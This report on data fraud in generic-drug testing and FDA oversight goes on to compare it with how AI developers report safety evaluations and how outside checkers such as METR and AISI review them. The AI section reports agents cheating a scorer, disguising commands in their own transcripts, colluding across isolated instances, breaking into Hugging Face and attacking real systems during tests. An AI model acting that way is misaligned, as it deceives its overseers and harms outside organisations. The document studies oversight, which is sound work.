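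The company can ask the court to end the decree only after its plants have met all the conditions and then complied continuously for 60 months. Sun's Halol plant in Gujarat, which never belonged to Ranbaxy, was under an import alert in September 2025 following an FDA inspection that June, according to Pharma Manufacturing's *Not a good week for India’s Sun Pharma and API manufacturer Hikal* (2025).

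## Computer records, contract laboratories and unannounced visits, 2010 to 2026

At Able Laboratories, FDA inspectors had examined only paper records. After 2010 they examined laboratory computers more closely, and at several Indian plants they found failed results that analysts had hidden or deleted. FDA reviewers also caught contract laboratories submitting blood results that were too alike to be real. The agency tried to detect more falsified data through unannounced inspections, but it was losing experienced inspectors and had little firm evidence about which kinds of inspection work best.

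### What an audit trail records

Drug laboratories use chromatographs to measure a drug's strength and impurities. An analyst injects a dissolved sample, and the instrument separates the substances in it and plots a peak for each one. A computer saves every run as a file. Good software also keeps an audit trail, a log of who ran, changed or deleted a file, and when.

Suppose a batch may contain no more than 0.20% of an impurity, and an analyst tests it unofficially the day before the real test.

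| Time | Entry in the audit trail | What the company reports |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, 15:05 | Analyst runs "test 417" | Nothing |
| Monday, 15:40 | Software calculates 0.26% impurity | Nothing |
| Monday, 15:48 | Analyst deletes the file | Nothing |
| Tuesday, 09:10 | Analyst runs "batch 417" | A test of batch 417 |
| Tuesday, 09:45 | Software calculates 0.19% impurity | 0.19%, pass |

The report would show only one test, which passed, but an inspector who opened the audit trail would also see Monday's run and the deletion.

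Analysts need to check that the instrument is working before a test, but they should use a reference solution for this and keep the results. If they use the batch itself, they can test it off the record until it passes and then run the official test, as RAPS explained when the practice came to light at Sun Pharma. If random variation gives a bad batch a 30% chance of passing any one test, it has an 88% chance of passing at least one of six (1 − 0.7⁶).

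Inspectors can also detect manipulation from the timing of test runs. *US FDA Warning letter*, a 2016 post on the blog hopejobsworld, reproduced the FDA's letter to Sri Krishna Pharmaceuticals in Hyderabad. According to the audit trail, an analyst there had injected eleven samples with identical or similar names between one and fifteen seconds apart. A run normally takes minutes, so these could hardly have been eleven complete tests on one instrument. Managers admitted that staff ran trial injections before the ones they reported. The laboratory kept the trial files on separate drives and had deleted some of the originals.

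An audit trail is useful only if the laboratory switches it on and analysts can't get around it. In November 2014 the FDA warned Cadila, another Indian company, that it lacked controls to stop staff from manipulating electronic data. RAPS (2014) wrote that a dozen other Indian manufacturers had already been in the same position.

### Deleted files at Sun Pharma's Karkhadi plant

FDA inspectors visited Sun Pharma's plant in Karkhadi, Gujarat, from 13 to 16 November 2013, before Sun bought Ranbaxy. BioSpace's *FDA Slams Sun Pharmaceutical Industries Ltd For Continued Violations At Plant* (2014) reproduces the warning letter that followed.

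The plant's gas chromatographs had no audit trail for deletions, and the software's file naming made them harder to notice. If an analyst deleted run 10 from a folder of runs 1 to 10, the software reused its name for the next run, so the sequence still seemed unbroken. But the inspectors found many deleted files on the computer, and some had the same names as official files but different creation times and data.

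The plant's liquid chromatographs had the same problem with trial runs. On 26 August 2011 an employee tested samples from a 12-month stability study and then deleted the raw data. The run names included the last three digits of the batch numbers, so the inspectors could match the deleted runs to the official tests. The next day the laboratory tested one of the batches for unknown impurities and reported that it was within the limit, although the same batch had exceeded the limit several times in the deleted runs.

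A senior quality-control officer confirmed that staff had often run such trials. The inspectors found 5,301 deleted chromatograms on a single computer that operated two instruments. Only some of these files were trial runs of batches, and many of those runs may have passed. Sun's own investigation found 47 apparent trial runs with failing results, and the company had sold some of the batches involved in the United States.

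Staff sometimes deleted data from tests run after a material had already passed. A recovered raw material passed its test on 11 February 2012. The next day, an analyst ran more samples and deleted the files. During the inspection, staff calculated the results of those runs at the inspectors' request, and the material failed.

Sun responded by retesting samples from the affected batches. The FDA did not accept this, because Sun had not investigated what caused the original failures.

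The inspectors also found about ten waste bags of torn manufacturing and laboratory records, including six forms for extending the deadline on a correction. Only three of these forms had an official copy. An employee who had torn up the record of a balance check said the first check had used the wrong weights. That may have been an honest mistake, but GMP rules require companies to keep records of mistakes too.

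The inspectors had four days at Karkhadi, the same as the FDA's team had at Ranbaxy's Dewas plant in 2006, but they spent part of that time on files and papers the company had never meant to show anyone.

Sun had different problems at Halol, also in Gujarat. In September 2014, inspectors there documented water damage and leaks in areas where the company made injectable drugs (Brennan, 2015, *FDA Warns Sun’s India Plant Over Sterility Concerns*). The FDA withheld approvals for new products from the plant. In spring 2022, inspectors found poor sterile practices at a Sun plant in Gujarat, and the FDA put that plant on import alert seven months later (Eglovitch, 2023, *FDA cites Sun Pharma with litany of GMP violations*).

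### Cetero's clean records

A dishonest contract laboratory can spoil the evidence for dozens of companies' drugs. Patrick Stone, an FDA inspector, had made routine visits to Cetero Research's laboratory in Houston for a decade. Other contract laboratories gave him piles of paper about failed runs and how chemists had fixed them. Cetero's records had almost no errors, but they often had gaps that staff filled only when asked. Stone later said the FDA should have wondered why something was always missing, according to *FDA Lets Drugs Approved on Fraudulent Research Stay on the Market*, a ProPublica investigation published in Scientific American.

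Cashton Briscoe, who operated an instrument that measured drugs in blood, had evidence that the records were so clean because chemists had copied good control readings from one run into another, changed dates, and kept failed runs in a hidden filing system. Each run included control samples, and if the instrument misread them, the chemist had to stop, document the failure, recalibrate and start again. But Cetero paid its Houston chemists by the number of runs they completed in a day, and some doubled or tripled their income under this system.

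Briscoe's lawyer wrote to the company in April 2009. In June Briscoe called the FDA and agreed to meet Stone, but did not turn up. Two days later Cetero told the agency about the allegations and said it had hired an outside auditor. Stone's team did not arrive until 3 May 2010. Employees wheeled in eight carts of boxes holding five years of data from about 1,400 drug trials. Stone recalled the laboratory's president saying, "You got us."

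Cetero's lawyer blamed six chemists, whom the company had fired, and said there was no evidence that any result was wrong. But in July 2011 the FDA told Cetero that it had significant concerns about all the Houston bioequivalence data from April 2005 to June 2010. The FDA had approved about 100 drugs on the American market, 81 of them generics, at least partly on the basis of tests from those years. Most applications were on paper, so the FDA had to ask the manufacturers which ones depended on Cetero.

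In April 2012, nearly three years after Briscoe's call, the agency settled on narrower requirements.

| When Cetero did the work | What the FDA required |
|---|---|
| April 2005 to February 2008 | Reanalyse the stored blood or repeat the study |
| March 2008 to August 2009 | An independent audit of the data |
| September 2009 onwards | Nothing |

The FDA chose the last date because that was when Cetero ordered staff to stop one kind of misconduct. But FDA inspectors had found continuing problems as late as December 2010.

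Drug makers had six months to comply. A year after the agreement, the FDA had received the required submissions for 53 drugs and had finished reviewing 21. It refused to name the drugs and had not pulled any of them from sale. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) had withdrawn seven medicines that Cetero had tested.

Janet Woodcock, who ran the FDA's drug centre, argued that withdrawing so many drugs would alarm patients, and that repeating tests on volunteers carried some risk. She said the reviews so far had found no problems, but they covered only 21 drugs, about a fifth of the total. Some companies had taken their drugs off the market without submitting new studies, so the reviewed drugs may have been the better ones.

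One of the drugs was an ibuprofen capsule that a large grocery chain sold. Its maker learned about Cetero from the FDA in August 2011, and the agency received new data in January 2012. The new study was acceptable, but people had been buying the capsule for at least five months without reliable evidence of its equivalence.

### Two failures that made a pass

In November 2019, FDA inspectors visited Synchron Research Services, a contract laboratory in Ahmedabad, and asked it to recalculate a bioequivalence study of 72 volunteers in two parts. The FDA described the results in a letter to the company.

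| Volunteers | Peak concentration, copy against brand (90% interval) | Total exposure, copy against brand (90% interval) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 41 | 136% (116–159%) | 123% (110–137%) | Fail |
| 42 to 72 | 74% (61–89%) | 75% (63–89%) | Fail |
| All 72 | 104% (90–119%) | 99% (89–110%) | Pass |

The copy seemed much too strong in the first group and much too weak in the second, and the two errors cancelled out. Swapping the labels on the copy's and the brand's blood samples would have inverted each ratio. For peak concentration, 136% would have become 74%, which matches the second group's figure. The match is looser for total exposure, where 123% would have become 81% but the second group's figure was 75%.

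The inspectors also found 16 pairs of volunteers with nearly identical blood curves. Each pair had one person from the first group and one from the second, which suggested that the laboratory had analysed some people's blood twice under different numbers. A loose notebook at the laboratory listed 14 of the 16 pairs.

Synchron said the employee in charge of the freezers had used the notebook to keep track of pre-dose samples that needed retesting. The FDA checked this against the laboratory's records. Samples from 66 volunteers had needed retesting, but the page listed only 28 people. The employee had not taken the relevant samples out of the freezer for 13 of those 28. Synchron also did not explain why the numbers were in pairs.

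Synchron argued that the drug's absorption varied a lot, and pointed to four of its other studies that showed similar patterns. But high variability would make two people's curves less likely to match, and should not have split the volunteers into two neat groups. The FDA had found no such patterns in other laboratories' studies of the same drugs. It concluded that Synchron's defence had made matters worse by suggesting that the problem affected more than one study.

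The FDA agreed that Synchron's study records were complete. An auditor who checked only that every form was present and signed would have found nothing wrong.

The FDA wrote to Synchron about its suspicions in March 2021. In September 2021, 22 months after the inspection, it announced that companies had to repeat Synchron's studies. It took the same step against Panexcell, a laboratory in Mumbai. More than 100 generic applications, and possibly as many as 200, lost their equivalence ratings because of the two laboratories, according to Citeline's *More Than 100 Applications Lost Equivalence Rating*.

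### Reviewers look for copied blood

Cases like this have given FDA headquarters a larger part in finding fraud. *Data Integrity and Data Quality Issues in Abbreviated New Drug Applications* (Ren, 2026), a presentation by an FDA official, explains that reviewers use software to look for curves that are too similar. They also compare a suspicious study with studies of the same drug at other laboratories, and check whether a drug passed in a small study at the suspect laboratory after failing in a larger one elsewhere. If they still have doubts, they ask for a for-cause inspection.

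Reviewers can also compare applications from different companies. Ren described a laboratory that measured how two companies' skin products passed through donated skin. Results for a donor in one study were almost identical to those for a donor in the other. Neither company would normally have seen the other's application, but the FDA had both. In March 2025, the FDA rejected certain studies by Raptim Research, of Mumbai, because skin test results appeared false, according to RAPS.

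These methods work best against people who copy data. Someone who invented figures with realistic variation would be harder to catch, and so would a company that switched its samples, as Bolar did.

A suspicious pattern in the data of Synapse Labs, a contract laboratory in Pune, persisted through many inspections. In June 2024 the FDA told Synapse that it was rejecting all of its studies. In one of them, Synapse had given an iron product to four groups of volunteers a few days apart. Total exposure from the generic was 118%, 136% and 122% of that from the brand in the first three groups, and the study would have failed on those results alone. The fourth group's figure of 83% brought the study within the limits. In another study, staff had replaced valid results with new ones, without which the drug would have failed.

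Synapse protested that several regulators, including the FDA, had inspected it before without detecting false data. Independent monitors and its clients had also audited it and reported nothing critical. The FDA did not consider this an explanation for the data, but it reflects poorly on the earlier inspections. Spanish inspectors had raised similar concerns about 18 other studies, and the EMA's medicines committee had recommended suspending many of the drugs involved.

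The FDA acted faster and more openly than it had over Cetero. It gave companies 30 days to say whether they would repeat the tests or withdraw their generics, and expected new data within a year, according to the FDA's *Notification to Pharmaceutical Companies* (2024). Meanwhile, the drugs stayed on sale with a "BX" rating, which means the data are insufficient to show that they are equivalent to the brand-name versions. Doctors can still prescribe them, but the FDA does not recommend that pharmacists substitute them automatically.

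The agency still would not name the drugs that relied on Synapse, because that information is confidential by law. It had found no safety problems in reports from patients and doctors, though patients may not notice that a drug is weak.

### Arriving without warning

Foreign plants, unlike most American ones, could get up to 12 weeks' notice of an FDA inspection. RAPS reported that Mary Denigan-Macauley of the Government Accountability Office (GAO) told Congress this notice made inspectors less likely to see how a plant really operated.

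Altaf Lal, who took over the FDA's India office in mid-2013, proposed making every inspection in India unannounced or on short notice. The agency agreed that December. In January 2014 an inspector named Baker was due to make an unannounced visit to a plant in northern India on a Monday. Fearing that the plant had heard about it, Baker and a colleague arrived on Sunday and went straight to the quality-control laboratory. Katherine Eban described the visit in a New York Times article quoted by the blog Chemjobber (2019), and called the programme's results "instantaneous".

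Unannounced visits became frequent enough that Business Standard's *Surprises can be unpleasant* (2014) complained about them. That December an FDA team had visited India's drug regulator unannounced, just as its chief was about to address the press.

Stories like Eban's make it plausible that advance notice helps companies hide problems, but they can't show how much it helps. Inspectors may also choose to surprise plants they already suspect, where they would find more problems however much notice they gave. In March 2022 the FDA began a more careful comparison in India, which it later extended to China. GAO's *FDA Should Implement Strategies to Retain Its Inspection Workforce* (2024) describes the design. One group of plants gets at most 72 hours' notice, and sometimes less than an hour, while the other gets at least eight weeks. The FDA planned to conduct about 250 inspections of each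 kind and compare their findings, time and cost.

By May 2024 the FDA had begun 94 unannounced and 20 announced inspections in India, and 16 unannounced and 12 announced in China. Travel restrictions and new Chinese security laws had slowed the work. At one Indian plant, inspectors found that the company had gone out of business, which a call beforehand might have revealed. Twice inspectors found another country's regulator already there, though this caused no difficulty.

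The comparison may not isolate the effect of surprise, even when it is complete. The FDA sends two investigators on each unannounced visit for safety reasons, whereas most of its inspections have traditionally had one. If many of the announced visits have only one, a difference in findings could come from the second investigator. The agency was still evaluating interim results in early 2025, according to Pharma Manufacturing.

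In May 2025 the FDA announced that it would make more unannounced visits to foreign plants. Its commissioner, Martin Makary, called advance notice a "double standard". The agency also planned to clarify its rules so that inspectors would refuse lodging and transport arranged by the companies they inspect. It said it already found serious deficiencies more than twice as often abroad as at home, even though foreign plants received advance notice. That comparison can't show the effect of advance notice, because foreign and American plants may differ in many other ways.

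An FDA enforcement official said the agency made more unannounced drug inspections in India and China in fiscal year 2026 than in the year before, according to RAPS's *FDA unannounced foreign inspections in China and India increased in FY 2026*. Contract laboratories also get unannounced visits. In September 2026, Alembic Pharmaceuticals said inspectors had come unannounced to its bioequivalence laboratory in Vadodara and issued no Form 483, according to Business Standard's *Alembic Pharma clears USFDA inspection at Vadodara bioequivalence facility* (2026).

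Unannounced visits are of limited use if inspectors can't understand the staff. Abroad, inspectors have generally relied on interpreters supplied by the company, who could soften an awkward answer. The FDA designed a trial of independent interpreters in China that would cover between 34 and 119 inspections, but in 2024 it postponed the trial to concentrate on unannounced visits.

### How often inspectors come

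In 2009 the FDA inspected 11% of foreign drug plants and 40% of American ones. By 2023 the gap had closed, as measured by GAO's count of inspections divided by its count of plants.

| Location | Inspections, 2019 | Inspections, 2021 | Inspections, 2023 | Plants, January 2024 | 2023 inspections per 100 plants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 305 | 9 | 212 | 592 | 36 |
| China | 167 | 25 | 90 | 487 | 18 |
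| All foreign countries | 977 | 59 | 621 | 2,763 | 22 |
| United States | 694 | 306 | 444 | 1,980 | 22 |

These are fiscal years, and the rates are rough because the FDA may visit a plant more than once a year. The foreign rate is also a little too low, since in 2023 the agency accepted almost 200 European inspection reports in place of its own visits. But foreign plants caught up partly because American plants were getting fewer inspections. Chinese plants got half as many inspections per plant as Indian ones.

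The HHS inspector general found that the FDA increased its inspections of generic drug plants from 226 in 2012 to 271 in 2013, RAPS reported. The share of plants with problems serious enough for official action stayed at 6 or 7%, so inspectors were finding more bad plants because they visited more plants, not necessarily because their inspections were better.

FDA inspections nearly stopped during the pandemic. Emily Cuddy, David Ridley and Yun Peng Lu studied monthly inspections and their outcomes in several regions from 2012 to 2022. At the end of that period, foreign inspections were still 79% below their earlier level, according to Duke Fuqua's *Professors Say the FDA Should Resume Rate of Inspections*. Eglovitch (2023) reported in *FDA’s lack of onsite inspections may have compromised drug quality, study says* that the pause may have harmed drug quality.

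Inspection results from those years are hard to interpret because the FDA saved its visits for urgent cases and mostly stopped visiting plants it had no reason to suspect. In 2021, 30% of its drug inspections found problems that called for official action, up from 13% in 2019, but the number of inspections that found such problems did not rise. With fewer visits to plants that were not under suspicion, the percentage would have gone up even if no plant had got worse.

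### When the same inspector returns

In *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?*, Ball, Siemsen and Shah (2017) reported signs that inspectors find less at plants they know well. They analysed seven years of FDA inspections of medical device makers to test whether a bad inspection predicted a later product recall. In 1,570 of the 4,767 inspections in their sample, the inspector had been to the same plant before.

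The outcome of an inspector's first visit was a good guide to later recalls, but it became unreliable on repeat visits. Citeline's *BFFs With FDA?* reported that the risk of a recall was 21% higher after a second visit by the same inspector and 57% higher after a third. According to Outsourcing-Pharma's *Rotating FDA inspections at manufacturers to reduce medical device recall rate* (2017), Ball thought that inspectors might become complacent, and the researchers suggested rotating them.

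Stone's years of routine visits to Cetero fit this explanation, but the study has limits. It covers devices, not drugs, and recalls are a poor measure of fraud, since a company that hides failures may never recall anything. The FDA also did not assign inspectors at random. If it tended to send the same person back to troubled plants, those plants would have had more recalls anyway. The figure for third visits rests on fewer cases, because only 285 inspections were an inspector's third or later visit to a plant.

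Drug inspections may also vary with the inspector. In June 2024 leaders of a House committee wrote to the FDA about "tremendous variation in inspection outcomes" in India and China. Some of the variation could reflect real differences between plants. The FDA could find out how much by sending two inspectors separately to the same plants, but its staff shortage would make this difficult.

### Asking for records from a distance

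A 2012 law allows the FDA to demand records from a drug plant without going there. The agency can also take action against a company that delays, limits or refuses an inspection. It rarely demanded records this way until the pandemic. In fiscal year 2021, it conducted nearly 600 record reviews to gather information it would normally have collected on a visit.

Records requests let the FDA cover many companies quickly. When hand sanitiser contaminated with methanol appeared in 2020, the FDA sent about 700 requests to manufacturers to find out whether they were testing for contaminants. It issued warning letters and import alerts to some that did not answer or answered badly. Some companies still refuse, and RAPS's *FDA warns Chinese API manufacturers for refusing records requests, quality oversight* describes warning letters to two Chinese ingredient makers that would not hand over records.

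A company that complies can still send false records. The FDA warned an Indian maker of over-the-counter drugs for submitting falsified logbooks, according to RAPS's *FDA warns firm in India for falsified logbooks*. A remote reviewer can compare the documents with one another but can't look in the refrigerators or waste bags.

Video has the same weakness, because the company holds the camera and inspectors see only what it shows them. Taking part is voluntary, so the FDA can't penalise a company for refusing to point the camera at a particular machine. The FDA made only nine live remote evaluations of drug plants between 2021 and 2023.

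Records seem more useful as preparation for a visit. Pink Sheet's *FDA Pilot Finds That Advance Records Yield More Inspection Findings* reports that inspectors in the pilot who received records in advance found more problems, although their inspections were no quicker. But a request for records can alert a company that a visit is coming. GAO reported that the FDA planned to use advance requests before some announced foreign inspections, which companies would already know about.

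### Inspectors who leave

These methods need experienced investigators, and the FDA has struggled to keep them. Its main pool has about 230 drug investigator positions, for which it hired 105 people and lost 105 between October 2021 and June 2024. The pool's vacancy rate rose from 9% in November 2021 to 16% in June 2024. Seven of nine investigator positions were vacant in the China office, as were four of seven in the India office.

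The new recruits could not immediately replace the people who left. An investigator typically needs two or three years' experience before inspecting a foreign plant alone, and 36% of the main pool had less. Senior staff had to train these investigators, which left less time for inspections.

Most investigators who left the pool took other jobs at the FDA. Officials said they left mainly because of travel and pay. One investigator left home on a Thursday and spent 41 hours in transit to reach a Monday inspection in China. The unannounced programme adds to the strain on staff, because it sends two people where one used to go.

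The FDA has raised pay and improved training, but cutting travel would mean fewer inspections in the short term. GAO recommended in November 2024 that the agency make a plan to deal with travel, workload and work-life balance. In March 2026 the FDA replied that it was filling vacancies and looking for ways to reduce the burden on each investigator, and GAO kept the recommendation open.

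## How AI developers report safety tests and who checks them, 2024 to 2026

AI developers, like generic drug makers, run many of the safety tests on their own products and write up the results. Tests of what a model can do or tends to do are called evaluations. Developers use some of them to check for dangers, such as whether a model can break into computers or will deceive its overseers. By December 2026 nobody had publicly established that a leading developer had invented the result of a safety evaluation. But developers had published claims that misled readers, and outside checkers usually saw only the records that a company agreed to show them.

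### How an honest result can mislead

A developer makes several choices between training a model and publishing a result. The invented claims below could all be literally true.

| Choice | Published claim | What the reader doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The model refused 99% of harmful requests | The company tested a different version from the one on sale |
| Test | It broke into none of 50 practice networks | The company left out the kind of network it was best at attacking |
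| Settings | It did not finish the attack | The company stopped it after an hour |
| Attempts | It failed to find the flaw | It had one try |
| Scoring | It solved 65 of 100 tasks | The other 35 were impossible |
| Summary | The records show no break-ins | The search missed some of the records |

A developer that wants to advertise a model's ability will give it many attempts and plenty of computing time. It could make the same model look harmless by limiting both. If a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 5% of attempts, a test with one attempt will miss the danger 95% of the time, while a test with twenty attempts has a 64% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95²⁰).

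The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, found that raising the usual computing limits changed how capable AI agents appeared and how fast they seemed to be improving. Agents are models that carry out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line.

Outside testers may also get a version of a model that isn't final. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research. One was a pre-release snapshot of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. A result from a snapshot applies to the released model only if later changes did not affect the behaviour tested.

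The same test can overstate or understate an AI agent's ability. In ExploitGym, an agent must use a specified flaw to break into a program and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports that ExploitGym's creators estimate 30 to 40% of the targets can't be broken into through the specified flaw. An agent that completed every possible task would therefore score only 60 to 70% and look weaker than it was.

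When OpenAI ran the test in July 2026, its agents worked out how to generate the flags without breaking into anything. OpenAI's scorer did not check how an agent had obtained its flag, so the agents could have got a perfect score by cheating. They did not know this and went to great lengths to fool such a check. That same month, AISI reported finding cheating in all of its own cyber evaluations.

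### Two versions of Llama 4

The best-known dispute over a reported AI result was about a popularity ranking, not a safety test. On 5 April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and announced that it ranked second on LMArena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed chatbots and vote for the better one. The model that earned that rank was an "experimental chat version", which Meta had tuned for conversation and did not release. The version that people could download ranked 32nd when LMArena tested it.

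The score was real, and the label was technically accurate because Meta had mentioned the experimental version in its announcement. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised, and LMArena changed its own policies. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led generative AI at Meta, denied a separate rumour that Meta had trained the model on test questions, and blamed uneven quality on software that still needed adjusting. In January 2026 Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different tests. LeCun had not led the Llama team, but his account fits LMArena's findings.

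Later in April 2025, Singh, Nan and colleagues reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on LMArena before the release. Testing many variants and publishing only the best score inflates the result even if every score is accurate. If 27 equally good variants have scores with a standard error of 10 points, the highest score will be about 20 points too high on average. Generic drug companies could once do much the same by leaving out failed bioequivalence studies.

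LMArena replied that any developer could test models privately. It also objected that the paper's simulation treated the variants as equally good, when a developer might have picked its best model. The second objection is a fair challenge to the size of the estimated effect, but a reader who sees one score still can't tell how many others there were.

### Safety claims that went too far

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real companies' systems three times during cyber evaluations. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a faulty set-up had connected them. Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures and said Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the simulation.

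The company later withdrew that explanation. Anthropic (2026) wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed". Its researchers had replayed the most serious incident, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and changed the evidence the model saw. Making it clearer that the internet was real did not meaningfully change what the model did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

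Anthropic had also undercounted. It had searched about 141,000 transcripts, records of what a model did and wrote in each run, but missed a set from runs with internet access. Staff noticed this in August only because they were assembling transcripts to share with METR, an outside group, and they found a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, looked more closely at 9.2 million of them, and found no others of similar or worse severity. It blamed the first mistakes on its wish to disclose quickly, which is believable, since it published the corrections itself.

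Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed misalignment (behaviour that departs from what developers intend) this severe. The company had never run a cyber exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether the target was real. Its reports on those tests could therefore have been fully accurate and still understated the problem. Anthropic has since built such a test, in which Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time and two newer models about 30%. The newer models did so only after stating that the environment was simulated. Because it was, Anthropic is cautious about predicting what they would do in the real world.

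In other cases, METR disagreed with a developer's conclusions from its evidence. In a February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. METR (2026) replied that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. On a separate Anthropic report about sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but called several supporting claims weak. METR would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Evidence from public use is helpful, but it comes too late to inform the decision to release a model.

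The disagreement continued over Anthropic's next risk report, in August. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

### Selection, error and fabrication

Meta selected a flattering version of its model, and Anthropic got the number and causes of incidents wrong. Neither is the same as reporting stability tests on samples that did not exist, as Ranbaxy did. By December 2026, no court, regulator or outside evaluator had publicly shown that a leading AI developer had done anything like that with a safety evaluation.

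A lack of proven falsification by AI developers is less reassuring than it sounds, because few outsiders have compared a developer's published safety results with its raw records. Before 1989, hardly anyone had established that generic drug companies were faking their tests, because the FDA had mostly just read what the companies sent in.

In the clearest example of falsified test records in AI, the models being tested falsified them. METR found that in over 7% of the transcripts it examined from OpenAI's ExploitGym runs, agents had disguised some of their actions, so that the record showed a different command from the one they had run. These disguises were small experiments, easy to spot, and meant to hide cheating from the scorer. A developer could therefore report its records in good faith and still pass on false information.

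### METR's six days at OpenAI

During those ExploitGym runs, the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack, mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate. This was the closest thing AI has had to a for-cause inspection, except that OpenAI requested it and set its scope.

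Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, worked at OpenAI for six days over three visits. OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit. It first gave them about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the break-in. After the investigators pointed out that this left gaps, OpenAI invited them back and gave them a broader set, bringing the total to about 1,300 transcripts. They also received more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had exchanged, and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

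To check whether the larger set was complete, METR picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. From this sample, it estimated that the agents in its set were responsible for well over 95% of the message activity, though parts of many transcripts were missing.

It had to rely on OpenAI for other things:

- METR could ask for data but could not search OpenAI's systems itself.
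- It could not run the model behind about 95% of the agents, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted after the incident.
- OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted. METR saw no sign to the contrary.
- On 6 July, while fixing a security hole, OpenAI had switched to a fresh copy of the software the agents used to communicate. This erased an earlier message board, and METR saw only one transcript from before then.

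OpenAI copied the later message board on 20 July. By 19 July, agents had gained administrator access to the computers that held it, so they might have changed the messages before OpenAI copied them. METR thought this unlikely but could not rule it out because it had no transcripts from that part of the incident.

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models read, so METR had AI agents do much of the reading. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same OpenAI model that powered about 5% of the agents under investigation. The model missed a large amount of data for one early chart and reported differences between two sets of transcripts that did not exist. It also tended to take the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. METR noticed no deliberate lies but was not confident that it would have noticed them.

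METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. METR also acknowledged that its investigators knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outside investigators in future. This affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stood by their findings. Unlike PharmaKinetics, which depended on Bolar for its income, METR depends on developers for access.

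Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) said that OpenAI had asked for an analysis of 7 to 13 July only. METR gave the official period as 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all of its transcripts dated from 7 July or later, so the difference was small. The scope OpenAI set excluded earlier incidents during training, the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's infrastructure, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation. OpenAI covered events before and after the attack in a separate report, which METR did not see before publication and did not check.

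Members of Congress criticized the limits. In a letter to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) asked whether the company had denied the investigators any information. He noted that other researchers had since found nearly 20,000 posts by agents on an abandoned German website. A week earlier, Representative Greg Casar (2026) had complained that OpenAI would not release logs requested in August. METR, however, called OpenAI very forthcoming and thought the exercise set an excellent precedent.

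### Access on the company's terms

Other METR reviews have involved much less access. When METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI answered an "assurance checklist", and METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) said the answers made METR more confident that the results were not misleading. Such answers can expose an honest misunderstanding about how a test was run, but they still depend on the developer telling the truth. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the risks from agents they used internally, which METR described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

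In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only Anthropic's internal report to work from in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. A METR review published 16 days later drew on far more material.

| METR review, 2026 | What it could examine | What the developer could do to the text |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents, August | About 1,300 transcripts, the agents' messages, interviews | Redact non-public information |
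| Anthropic on misalignment, October | Anthropic's internal risk report | Redact any part or block publication; it did neither |
| Anthropic on automated research, November | The private risk report and extensive other non-public data | Redact non-public information, though METR could disclose that it had |

Anthropic had by then agreed to give METR researchers employee-level access to its internal systems, as Abdullahi (2026) reported in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*. It also allowed employees to share confidential information for the investigation of its four cyber incidents. The agreement ran for eight weeks and could be extended only with both sides' consent. This is better access than many drug inspectors get, but Anthropic granted it voluntarily and could decline to grant it again.

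AISI runs its own tests, so it doesn't need a developer's records to find out how a model behaves. In September 2026, it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. AISI has also tested the monitoring systems that developers use internally. But it describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary, and testing a model can't show whether the developer reported its own tests accurately.

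Government testers can make mistakes too. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that the institute gives models open internet access and turns off some safety filters to see what the models might do in the wrong hands. On 28 July, its security staff noticed unusual data leaving its systems during a routine cyber evaluation. Agents had been taking unauthorised action against real people and organisations.

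### What the law requires

California has the most direct rule against false claims. Its law SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and, with each new model, a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments. They must disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, but they don't have to use any.

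The act bars developers from making "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they are following their own frameworks. Statements made in good faith are exempt if they were reasonable at the time. The rule could cover a selective report as well as an invented one, but only if the report concerned catastrophic risk, so it would not cover Meta's LMArena ranking. The state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation, a third of the amount the Ranbaxy consent decree set for each new untrue statement.

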